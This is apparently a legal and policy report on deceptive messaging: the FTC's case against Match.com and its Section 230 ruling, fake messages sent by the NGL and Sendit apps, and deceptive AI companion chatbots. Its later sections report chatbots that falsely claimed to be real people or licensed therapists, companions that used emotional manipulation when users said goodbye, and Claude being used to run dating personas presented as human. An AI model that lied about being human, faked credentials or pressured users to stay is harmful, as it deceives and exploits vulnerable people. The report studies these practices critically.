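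The complaint alleged that between 2013 and mid-2018, up to 25 to 30 per cent of the people who registered each day joined to run scams. In some months between 2013 and 2016, more than half of the opening instant messages and "favorites" that users received came from accounts Match had identified as fraudulent.

Match screened its users and flagged suspicious accounts for review. Until the review was over, it held back emails that a flagged account sent to subscribers but delivered those sent to free users, along with the usual advertisement.

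A free user who then paid might find the message and be in touch with a probable scammer. If Match had already deleted the sender's account, she found a notice that the profile was "unavailable". When customers complained about this, Match told them that it did not send misleading notifications and that the other member might have temporarily hidden his profile.

The FTC took its sales figures from Match's own analysis. Between June 2016 and May 2018, people bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of receiving an advertisement based on a fraudulent communication. If all those buyers had chosen the three-month package shown on a Match.com page in the complaint, at $23.99 a month, they would have paid about $36 million.

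A narrower count includes only the messages that Match would have withheld from subscribers. Match delivered about 4 million of these to about 2.25 million free users, more than 250,000 of whom, or one in nine, subscribed within 24 hours.

Neither figure shows how many sales the fraudulent messages caused. Some of these people would have subscribed that day anyway, and some had probably heard from genuine members too. A comparison with free users who had received only genuine messages would help, but the complaint doesn't include one. The figures are better evidence of what Match knew, because the company was counting the subscriptions that followed messages it had classed as fraudulent.

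Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, said in the FTC's announcement that Match "knew" the messages came from scammers. The complaint usually made the weaker claim that Match knew they were likely to come from scammers. Match later confirmed that 87.8 per cent of the accounts whose messages it had withheld were fraudulent. Some of the remaining accounts, about one in eight, may have belonged to honest people. This is a good reason to review a flagged account before deleting it, but it does not explain why Match protected only paying members during the review.

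Match denied the allegations. It said in court filings that it went "to extraordinary lengths, at great expense" to block illegitimate users, CBS News reported. A Match spokesperson accused the FTC of misrepresenting internal emails and relying on "cherry-picked data", according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Key FTC Claims Against Match.com*.

### The Section 230 ruling

Two of the FTC's five counts dealt with these messages. The first alleged that Match deceived free users by telling them that the senders wanted to date them. The second alleged that Match unfairly exposed new subscribers to people it suspected of fraud. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

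Judge Ed Kinkeade of the federal court in Dallas dismissed both counts for good on 24 March 2022. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)*, quotes much of his reasoning. Nobody disputed that Match provided an online service, so the ruling depended on who had supplied the content and whether the FTC's claims treated Match as the publisher of that content.

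The FTC argued that it was challenging only Match's own conduct in turning other people's messages into deceptive advertisements, not content supplied by anyone else. Kinkeade held that the harmful material was the scammer's message, not the advertisement Match generated from it. He compared the advertisements to recommendations and email notifications, which earlier courts had called "content-neutral tools" for passing on what users write. He also thought the FTC's underlying complaint was that Match had failed to screen accounts or warn people about them, and he regarded screening as a traditional function of publishers.

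The FTC cited *Anthony v. Yahoo!*, in which Section 230 did not protect a dating service accused of creating false profiles. Judge Kinkeade saw no similarity, because the FTC had not accused Match of creating the accounts or of deliberately advertising only the fraudulent messages. Any message between users could trigger the same kind of email.

He also reasoned that Match's fraud review fell under another part of Section 230, which protects services that restrict access to objectionable material in good faith. He dismissed the FTC's claim that Match had acted in bad faith as "merely semantics".

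The ruling is persuasive about automatic notices in general. Telling a user that someone has written to them is close to being part of delivering the message, and if a service were liable whenever the sender turned out to be a fraud, it would have to vet every message before announcing it.

Kinkeade's reasoning is less persuasive about these notices. Match itself wrote "he's expressed interest in you", and it sent the same words even when it already had reason to doubt them. In *Anthony*, Judge Whyte had held that Yahoo could be responsible for presenting expired profiles as current, although real users had written them. Kinkeade quoted an older decision saying that no service can screen millions of postings, but Match had already screened these senders and was acting on the results for its subscribers. The protection for restricting objectionable material also fits poorly, because the FTC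 was complaining about messages that Match let through.

Goldman's blog called the decision a "surprisingly bad loss" for the FTC. Other courts have been less willing to apply Section 230 to a company's own marketing claims. An Ohio appeals court refused Match Group the defence for such claims in May 2024, according to an update to the same post. In 2026 the judge in the OnlyFans case refused it for promises of "authentic" connections. Courts tend to protect the service when they start from the scammer's message rather than the sales pitch.

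### What the $14 million was for

In the same order, Kinkeade ruled that the FTC could not recover money for customers under the first four of its five counts, according to the docket on PacerMonitor. The ruling was in line with a Supreme Court decision that had narrowed the agency's powers the year before. The FTC had been seeking $844 million, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Avoid $844 Million Fine For Defrauding Customers*.

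Section 230 was therefore only one of the obstacles to refunds for Match's customers. Even if the counts about scammers' messages had survived, the FTC could have won little more than an order to stop, and Match said it had stopped both practices in mid-2018.

The FTC had added a Match subsidiary to the case, and in August 2022 the judge dismissed the same two claims against it (Mealey's, *Judge Again Dismisses 2 FTC Claims Against Match As Barred Under*, 2022). The other claims moved slowly towards trial. In May 2025, as both sides filed witness lists, Match asked the judge to exclude any evidence about the dismissed claims.

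There was no trial. Match agreed to pay $14 million, and the FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), filed on 12 August, dealt with three other practices:

- Match had promised six free months to anyone who bought six months and did not "meet someone special", but put the conditions on a separate page. Between 2013 and 2016 customers bought nearly 2.5 million subscriptions with this guarantee and received only 32,438 free renewals. Match must now disclose the conditions clearly.
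- Customers had found it hard to cancel. The company's own head of customer service had written in 2016 that it took up to seven or eight clicks. Match must provide a simple way to cancel.
- Match had locked people out of accounts they had paid for after they disputed a charge with their bank and lost. The order forbids this.

The order imposes no rule about advertising messages from flagged accounts, and Match neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. When the FTC announced the settlement, it listed these three practices as the allegations in its 2019 complaint and did not mention the scammers' messages, and the $14 million was not a penalty for them.

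*Federal Trade Commission v. Match Group Inc. Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, names 14 services that its terms cover. Tinder and Hinge, two of the group's best-known apps, are not among them. Since the settlement resolved everything in dispute, no appeals court will review trial judge Kinkeade's reading of Section 230 in this case.

### NGL

A teenager using an anonymous question app picks a prompt such as "ask me anything" and posts it with a link on Instagram or Snapchat. Friends follow the link and reply without giving their names. The app delivers the replies for free and sells information about who sent them.

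Faking a message takes even less work on an anonymous messaging app than on a dating site. JDI Dating had to give its fake persona HeidiHi a photograph, a home town and some hobbies. The operator of an anonymous app doesn't have to invent a sender, because the user will wonder which of her friends wrote the message.

In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office sued NGL Labs, maker of the app NGL ("not gonna lie"), and its founders, Raj Vir and Joao Figueiredo. The agencies alleged that the company sent users computer-generated messages, such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did", that appeared to come from their friends. Users could pay as much as $9.99 a week to find out who had written to them, but subscribers got hints instead of names, such as the time of the message, the sender's type of phone and a rough location. Executives privately dismissed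 customers who complained as "suckers".

The agencies accused NGL of deceiving users about both the messages and the paid service. They also said it had unfairly marketed the app to children and teenagers and falsely claimed that AI filtered out bullying. Other counts alleged violations of ROSCA, California law and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13.

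NGL and its founders settled at once for $5 million, made up of $4.5 million for refunds and a $500,000 civil penalty for the District Attorney's Office. The settlement also barred them from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18, a group that included some of NGL's most obvious customers. This was more restrictive than JDI's order, which let the company keep its business model as long as it disclosed its Virtual Cupids.

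### Sendit

Sendit was a similar app from Iconic Hearts, of Santa Monica, California. The federal government sued the company and its founder and chief executive, Hunter Rice, on 29 September 2025, after the FTC referred the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleged that the company sent its users about 279 million fake messages between early 2021 and at least late 2024, or roughly 200,000 a day. Staff called them "engagement posts" and drew them from a stock of more than 175.

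Some of the fake messages were flirtatious, such as "I like you guess who it is". Others, such as "have you done drugs" and "did you get with him or not", could make a teenager worry about what her friends knew. The company did not label any of them as its own until around late 2024.

The complaint describes a test that revealed the fakes. In November 2023, a user posted a Sendit prompt that nobody else could see and still got replies, including "your smile is cute:))". The user then bought a subscription to find out who had sent three of these messages. The hint for each was that the sender was in Long Beach and had an iPhone.

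This test is much better evidence than the repeated photographs and unanswered letters that early dating-site customers had to rely on, because outsiders could not have replied to a prompt they had not seen. It cannot show how many messages were fake, but any suspicious user could have tried it.

Each message had a button below it labelled "who sent it?" The button led to the "Diamond Membership", which usually cost $8.99 or $9.99 a week and renewed automatically. The higher price adds up to about $520 a year. The price appeared in tiny grey type under the button, and many buyers thought they were paying once to learn about one message.

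The company invented the hints for fake messages. Its hints about real senders were too general to identify anyone, at least until June 2024, and it generally charged another $29.99 to reveal a real sender's name. The government estimated revenue from members misled in this way at tens of millions of dollars.

### What Rice knew, and who the users were

In February 2022, after many complaints, Apple threatened to remove Sendit from its app store. According to the lawsuit, Rice told Apple that the company would make the hints more specific and ensure that real people sent all the messages. It did neither. The FTC told the company in July 2023 that it was under investigation, but the fake messages continued for more than a year afterward.

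He had also designed the app for young people. The complaint says that he developed it with a 13-year-old relative, contacted the relative's friends to encourage them to use it, and later paid teenagers with a social media following to promote it. Users could look up their elementary, middle or high school in the app. In 2022, more than 116,000 users said they were under 13.

The government brought four counts. The first, under COPPA, alleged that the company collected children's data without notifying their parents or getting consent. The second alleged that it deceived users about where the messages came from and what a membership provided. The third alleged that it unfairly used fake messages to sell subscriptions to children and teenagers. The fourth, under ROSCA, concerned the poorly disclosed weekly charges.

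In the unfairness count, the government emphasized who was paying. Parents often supplied the card, and neither they nor their children could avoid the loss while they believed the messages were real. The government found no benefit that offset this loss. Someone who has asked her friends a question gains nothing from a stranger's answer, whereas a dating service might at least argue that its fake profiles keep the site lively until more real members join.

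The government asked for civil penalties only under COPPA and ROSCA. The counts that deal directly with the fake messages carry no such penalty. A court can impose up to $53,088 for each COPPA violation, so one violation for each of the 116,000 children would make the maximum more than $6 billion. A court is unlikely to order anything close to that from a company of this size.

The complaint also seeks an injunction and an unspecified amount of money for customers. Its claims, including those about Rice, are the government's allegations.

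### The three services compared

| | Match.com | NGL | Sendit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the message | Outside users, many of them scammers | The operator | The operator |
| Operator's knowledge | It had flagged the sender as a likely fraud | It had generated the message itself | It had chosen the message from its own stock |
| Payment gate | Subscription to read the message and see who sent it | Up to $9.99 a week for hints about the sender | Usually $8.99 or $9.99 a week for hints, then $29.99 for a real sender's name |
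| Section 230 immunity | Yes, on both counts about the messages | No ruling, but a weak defence | A weak defence |
| Remedy | None for these messages; $14 million for other practices | $5 million and a ban on serving under-18s | Government seeks an injunction, money for customers and civil penalties |

Match's conduct was in one respect the least blameworthy of the three. Match only strongly suspected that a message was fraudulent, whereas NGL and Iconic Hearts knew their messages were fake because they had produced them. Match also spent money on finding scammers.

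But Match's customers faced the worst losses, because those who paid to read a scammer's email could go on to lose their savings. A Sendit user stood to lose a subscription fee and some peace of mind. The FTC estimated that Americans had reported losing $884 million to romance scams between 2015 and 2017, though not all of this involved dating sites, let alone Match.com.

The outcome in court depended on who wrote the message, not on how much harm it could do. If other judges follow Kinkeade, an operator that wants its free users to get messages from attractive strangers is legally safer tolerating scammers than creating fake profiles itself. Kinkeade noted that Match sent the same kind of advertisement for everyone's messages, which suggests that an operator that singled out fraudulent messages to advertise would have a harder case. The ruling doesn't cover messages from the operator's own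 language model, where authorship is a separate question.

### Congress and other people's fakes

Match's handling of scammers came up again in September 2025, when Senators Hassan and Blackburn wrote to the company. *Hassan and Blackburn Letter to Match Group* cited the FTC's 2019 complaint. Congress's Joint Economic Committee then held an inquiry and published its report on 13 October 2026. Maggie Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, presented it as her own investigation in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

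The report was mainly about Tinder and Hinge, and Greig (2026) gave its main findings in *Congressional probe faults Match Group for failing to rein in dating app scams*. Between January and September 2025, honest users of the two apps were paired with almost 1.5 million accounts belonging to scammers or "other bad actors". On Tinder, views of a typical scammer's profile rose by more than 700 per cent between May 2024 and December 2025. The report also said Match Group knew that Tinder was more likely to show people a scammer's profile than an ordinary user's.

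One possible explanation is that scammers choose attractive photographs and an app promotes profiles people are likely to want to see. If so, Tinder may have favoured scammers unintentionally. But a company that learns of this can change the ranking. Under Kinkeade's ruling, knowing about it would probably not make Match liable, because he treated recommendations as neutral tools.

The committee's staff also found from internal documents that Tinder had gone years without updating its machine-learning models for detecting scammers. An outside researcher told them that the app would need to retrain the models at least monthly. Match Group introduced a newer model in early 2026, after the committee pressed it.

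A company official called the claim about outdated models "false and misleading". Yoel Roth, a senior executive, said the report mischaracterised Match Group's spending on safety. He pointed to Face Check, a video-selfie test that Tinder has required of new users since October 2025. The company told investigators that in American trials the test cut users' interactions with scam accounts by 70 per cent. A face check can confirm that a living person matches the photographs, but it may not stop a scammer who is willing to show his own face.

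The report implies that a dating service should use up-to-date tools to look for scammers, and should avoid promoting them to other users. This would be demanding, because the service would have to act before anyone complained. The report does not make this a legal duty, because a committee's findings are not binding.

A week later the president signed the Romance Scam Prevention Act, which does create a duty, though a narrower one. A dating service that bans an account for fraud must notify everyone who has communicated with that account, according to *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams* (Shiel, 2026). The Senate had passed the act unanimously in late September. Many scammers move a conversation to another app early on, so a victim may keep talking to the scammer and sending money long after the dating service has deleted the scammer's profile.

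The new law would have helped some of Match.com's customers. A subscriber who had exchanged messages with a scammer would have received a warning after Match deleted the scammer's account. The FTC said that Match often told such users nothing. It is less clear whether the law would cover a subscriber who only received a message and paid to read it after the account was gone, since she may not have "communicated" with anyone. Nothing in Shiel's description of the law suggests that Match would have to refund her or stop advertising messages from accounts still under review.

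The duty also begins only when the service bans someone, so a company that investigates slowly has fewer warnings to send. A customer learns from each warning that the service let a fraudster reach her. The law therefore depends on the kind of active searching that the committee called for in its report but could not require.

It will do little about fakes that the operator runs itself. JDI Dating would not have banned its own fake profile, HeidiHi, for fraud, so nobody who wrote to that profile would have received a warning.

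## AI companions that admit to being software, 2023–2026

JDI Dating and Ashley Madison made money because their users thought a person was writing to them. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI present their chatbots as software, but their operators can still deceive users in other ways. A chatbot may claim to be human or to hold a professional licence, despite the notice above the chat. It may claim to have feelings just as the user tries to leave or reaches a paywall. The company may exaggerate what its product does for people who are lonely or ill.

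### "I'm REAL"

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, began packing for a trip to New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta offered on Facebook Messenger. His wife was alarmed, because he no longer knew anyone in the city and had had cognitive difficulties since a stroke eight years earlier. According to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), the chatbot was a variant of a persona Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. In romantic chats it had repeatedly told Wongbandue that it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and given him an address. Harrison Dupré's *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot* quotes one message: "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" Wongbandue fell in a car park on his way to the train and died three days later.

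Meta declined to comment on the death. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*, a spokesperson said only that the bot "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". The statement did not address the family's complaint that the bot had claimed to be a real woman and told their relative to visit. The bot's Instagram profile is no longer active, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*.

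Horwitz (2025), who investigated the case for Reuters, found that Meta's guidelines for generative AI allowed its bots to claim to be real. Meta therefore can't easily avoid blame by calling the claim an unforeseen malfunction. After Reuters asked about the guidelines, Meta changed what they allowed in chats with children, but that change would not have helped the 76-year-old man in this case.

The order against JDI required that nothing else in a communication contradict the disclosure, and few statements contradict a notice about AI more directly than "I'm real." Meta could respond that it labels its AI characters and that a reasonable adult who has read the label will take the statement as part of the game. But a user who wants reassurance that a chatbot is real has also begun to wonder, and a false answer leads that user to the wrong conclusion. Wongbandue's illness makes his case less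 typical. The FTC would probably judge the message by its effect on an ordinary adult, since nothing suggests that Meta aimed Billie at people with cognitive impairments.

California's 2018 bot law would probably not have covered these chats, because Billie was not being used to sell Wongbandue anything or win his vote. In response to the case, New York Governor Kathy Hochul pointed out that her state already required such bots to identify themselves, and she urged Congress to adopt a similar rule.

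### Licence numbers for imaginary therapists

A chatbot that admits to being software can also give false qualifications. In April 2025 a reporter told a therapist character on Instagram that she was severely depressed and asked whether it was licensed. It said it was, claimed a doctorate and more than ten years' experience, and gave her a licence number. Users had made such characters with Meta's AI Studio, according to 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*.

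That June, 22 consumer, privacy and labour groups asked the FTC and every state to investigate Meta and Character.AI. Their complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), includes their own tests. A Meta character called "therapyy" claimed licences in Washington, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. It offered a "secure link" to proof, but the page did not exist. Character.AI's most popular therapist character, with more than 46 million interactions, claimed to have been in practice since 1999. When the testers asked for its licence number, it said professional ethics forbade it to give one.

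The groups also made their own "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. It told a tester that it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a number that matched nobody on the state's register. Both companies can say that their users create the characters, which matters under Section 230, but in this test the company's model produced a false claim that contradicted the user's description. The groups argued that a creator writes little more than a name, a description and a greeting, so Section 230 should not protect the company for what the model adds.

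The claims about confidentiality may be even easier to challenge than the claims about licences, because a label reading "this is AI" does nothing to correct them. A user who reads that a therapist is a chatbot has some reason to doubt its diploma, but a chatbot could still keep secrets. "Therapyy" told a tester that their conversation was completely confidential and protected by health-privacy law, and Character.AI's therapist promised confidentiality except where a court demanded disclosure. But both companies' privacy policies let them use what people typed for purposes such as product development and marketing.

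Both companies showed warnings. Meta's was a short notice that AI generates the messages and that some may be inaccurate. Character.AI had a better one, which stated that the therapist was not a real person or a licensed professional, though in smaller type than the words "licensed CBT therapist". Both warnings disappeared from view after the first few messages. After the tester stopped using the app, Character.AI also sent emails with subject lines announcing that the therapist had sent a message. Over 18 days, these emails promoted ten different therapist characters, and none included the warning.

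The companies' terms forbade using characters to get professional advice, but that defense is weaker because they kept promoting characters whose names suggested they gave it. Character.AI already blocked some characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler, so the groups reasoned that it could also block characters presented as licensed professionals.

Meta refused to answer several questions about therapy bots, 404 Media reported in *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*. By the time 404 Media wrote about the complaint in *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*, Meta's characters had started giving a canned reply that they were not licensed, which suggests the fix was not technically difficult. Four senators also asked Meta how it would stop bots from faking credentials and who would profit from the "intimate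 thoughts" that users shared with them, according to Senator Booker's office in *Booker, Padilla, Welch, Schiff Request Answers from Meta About Deceptive AI Chatbots*.

### What companions write when users say goodbye

A chatbot's claim to be human or licensed is plainly false, but it is less clear whether a companion deceives users by claiming to need them. Such claims may earn the operator more money. Companion apps make money from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertising, so most of them benefit from longer conversations.

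De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations across three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. They then tested how the six most-downloaded companion apps responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

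The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The 37 per cent average in the researchers' summary excludes Flourish; the figure for all 1,200 replies is 31 per cent.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Roughly a fifth implied that the companion would suffer, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Others hinted at something the user would miss (16 per cent), described holding the user back by force (13 per cent) or ignored the user's goodbye (3 per cent). Some replies used more than one of these tactics.

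The audit by De Freitas and colleagues doesn't show why the apps produced these replies. A company might have instructed its model to keep users talking, or trained it on whatever kept them talking, or the model might have learned to do this from fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the audit used popular characters chosen at random, and a jealous-boyfriend character is supposed to object when the user leaves. Role-play is a weaker excuse for Replika, which offers a single companion "who cares". The FTC would not have to prove intent to show deception, but a company that had tested these lines and kept them would look much worse than one that had never noticed them.

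### How much longer people stayed

To measure the effect, the researchers built a companion called Jessie and had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one from a fictional company's companion, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

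| Jessie's reply | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Negative reactions among people who wrote back | Intent to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | not measured | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 4% | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 33% | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 11% | 60 |
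| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 6% | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 21% | 70 |

People who were promised "one more thing" sent more than 15 times as many messages as those who got a neutral farewell. The ratio is so large partly because almost nobody writes again after a neutral farewell. The line gained Jessie only about three messages and 82 seconds per conversation, but on an app with a daily message allowance, three more messages bring the user closer to having to pay.

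In the first experiment, statistical tests linked the extra messages people sent to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. Angry people sent more messages but didn't stay much longer, because they wrote back to complain and then left. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after 15. It raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change expected enjoyment.

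The lines that made people angriest were also the ones that most made them want to leave for good. A chatbot that pretends to grab the user's arm gains its operator 47 seconds but risks losing the customer. People rated the most effective line as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, yet they were no more likely to want to quit the app, warn others or see the company sued. Market pressure may therefore discourage clingy companions while rewarding those that tease users.

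The participants in these experiments were paid and had just met the companion. The results don't show how the same line affects someone who hears it every night for a year, or how it affects a 14-year-old.

### Sixteen people who had dated a chatbot

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, which appeared in September 2026, Chen and Hiniker looked at longer relationships. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romance with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation. The participants had used companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Kindroid, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

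Many of the companions expressed needs. One woman's companion repeatedly asked her every morning whether she really loved him. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Others claimed to be more real than the apps' labels indicated. One told its user that its existence was "simply the truth". When another woman tried to end a relationship with a possessive character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships.

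One participant linked this behaviour directly to payment. Her AI boyfriend would quarrel with her and block her, and she had to send messages to win him back. The quarrels quickly used up her fixed daily allowance of free messages, "and then you have to pay for more". They encouraged paid messaging much as flirtation did on the credit-based dating sites.

The study is good evidence that these things happen and of how they feel, but not of how often they happen. Chen and Hiniker found participants through online forums and by approaching people who had posted about their AI relationships, and the participants chose which excerpts to share. They also write that companies "designed" companions to hold on to users, which interviews with users can't establish. The woman whose companion threatened suicide had chosen a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure in a book. Nobody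 outside the company behind the quarrelsome AI boyfriend knows whether the company influenced when the quarrels happened.

In 2025, users who tried to delete their Character.AI accounts saw a notice warning that they would lose "the love that we shared" (quoted in Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*). The company clearly wrote this notice itself, so it can't attribute the wording to a model's unpredictable output or to the characters other users create.

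### Replika and the claims made in advertisements

Luka, the company behind Replika, faces accusations about its chatbot and its advertising. In January 2025, three advocacy groups, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode, petitioned the FTC to investigate it. According to *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), the petition alleged that Replika's companions sent users blurred "romantic" pictures, and that tapping one brought up an offer to upgrade. It also alleged that messages about upgrading arrived during especially emotional or sexual parts of a conversation. If this is true, Replika's payment gate resembled JDI's, except that the user knew a machine had sent the picture.

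The accusations about advertising fit ordinary consumer law better. The groups said that Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated scientific research, and made unsupported claims about how well Replika taught languages and coached people on their finances. Luka is open about Replika being software, but the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) alleges that its advertisements carried testimonials from invented users, with real people's social media handles attached to make them look genuine.

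Telling users that Replika is software does not affect any of these claims. A person may know this and still pay for Replika because an advertisement says it treats depression. That claim can also be tested, unlike a claim about a machine's feelings. De Freitas and other colleagues had earlier found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness. This supports a modest version of the claim, but it doesn't show that Replika treats an illness, which Encode says the company promised.

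Replika did not answer Chow's requests for comment. The petition is a request by private groups, not an FTC case, and its allegations remain untested. In March 2026 the advertising watchdog Truth in Advertising (2026) complained to the FTC about Shapes, a company that used the names and images of celebrities including LeBron James and Beyoncé to promote AI chatbots. The group had asked some of the celebrities' representatives about this but received no answer.

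### The FTC's questions and the states' accusations

The FTC's main action on companions so far has been an inquiry. On 11 September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots worked: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka was not among them. The agency asked how the companies made money from engagement, developed and approved characters, and checked for harm to children, and what they told users and parents.

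The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC issued them under its power to study an industry without a particular case in view. Such studies can be slow, and the one on social media and video services took nearly four years, from orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024. The question about engagement is the most promising for learning about deception, because the answers could show whether companies measured what happens after a user says goodbye. In October 2026 the agency also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links those to concern about the risks of the most advanced models, not companionship.

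Kentucky filed a five-count complaint against Character.AI's owner and its two founders in January 2026. The state seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) summarises the complaint. On deception, the state alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young users, and that characters calling themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors gave minors mental health advice. It also alleges that the app exposed minors to sexual content and material about self-harm and drew them in with characters modelled on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and that the company collected children's data without their parents' consent.

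Kentucky could win its child safety or privacy claims without showing that any child misunderstood what a chatbot was. Its deception claim depends more on what the company told families than on what the characters told children. The suit therefore may not resolve whether an operator is responsible when a chatbot labelled as AI claims to be a doctor.

Arizona has sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving people about ChatGPT's safety, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. This case is also about a company's assurances, and the product is a general-purpose chatbot.

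Character.AI's owner has since filed for bankruptcy, which tests whether its therapist chatbots' promises of confidentiality hold in practice. Several states had investigated the company after a family sued over a child's suicide in 2024, and had identified potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect users in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had restricted what minors could do on the app, but the states objected that the restrictions were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

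The company then proposed to auction the platform on 1 December, along with the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the plan, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). A user who had confided in the "licensed CBT therapist" had been told that only a legal process could expose what they said, with no mention of a possible sale.

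### Is "I miss you" a misrepresentation?

A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study stopped using Replika after her exams. When she logged in again several years later, her companion wrote that it had missed her. Hypothetically, the FTC might accuse an operator of deceiving users with that sentence.

The operator would reply that the user knows she is talking to software and has asked for a story in which it loves her, and that novelists are not sued for inventing characters. Some of the participants described their relationships this way. One man said of his companion, "She actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself", but was still moved when it said it wished it could cook for him. A companion that answered every tender message with a reminder that it felt nothing would be useless to him. There is also a political objection. Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump later made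 head of the FTC, wrote in 2024 that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He was discussing targeted advertising, but the principle would apply here.

But not every user keeps the fiction separate from reality. Another participant asked her companion whether it would find her if it came into the real world. It assured her that it would, and she concluded, "I think he probably really did love me." Chow reports that Replika's advertisements boasted that users forget they are talking to an AI, which makes it harder for the company to argue that every reasonable user remembers.

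"I miss you" also implies that something was waiting while the user was away. This is false whether or not machines can have feelings. A language model produces text only when something prompts it, and nothing on Replika's servers had spent those years wondering about her.

Unlike characters in a novel, companion chatbots can speak up when users try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues showed that the lines used at that moment change what people do, which is evidence that they are material. But the experiments do not show that a false belief caused the change. "I need you" kept people only 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell, and the most effective line, the promise of one more thing, expressed no feeling. More than half of the people who replied to "I need you" were simply being polite, and people can be courteous to a machine without believing that it will suffer.

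A further experiment could test whether the companion's plea to stay works by deceiving users or by pressuring them. Researchers could remind half the users, just before the goodbye, that the companion has no feelings and does not run while they are away. If the plea then stopped working, it had worked by deceiving people. If it worked just as well, the problem would be pressure, and the FTC would do better to call the practice unfair than deceptive. Losing 26 seconds is too small an injury to support an unfairness claim, but months of paid messages might be enough.

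On present evidence, "I miss you" is probably not deceptive during a romance the user has chosen. The case against it is much stronger when it appears in an email to someone who has stopped using the app, or beside an offer to upgrade, because there it works as an advertisement and the user has not asked for role-play. A threat of suicide is worse than either, because it presents harm as a real consequence of leaving, and a frightened user may not consider whether the threat is part of the story.

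A rule along those lines could let companions act as fond or as jealous as their users like in conversation, but require a plain answer when a user says goodbye, cancels, deletes an account or reaches a paywall. Flourish gave a plain answer in all 200 of 200 cases.

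## Dating apps that passed off AI personas as people, 2025–2026

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, reported that a studio based in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write to the Americans who joined them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for the personas.

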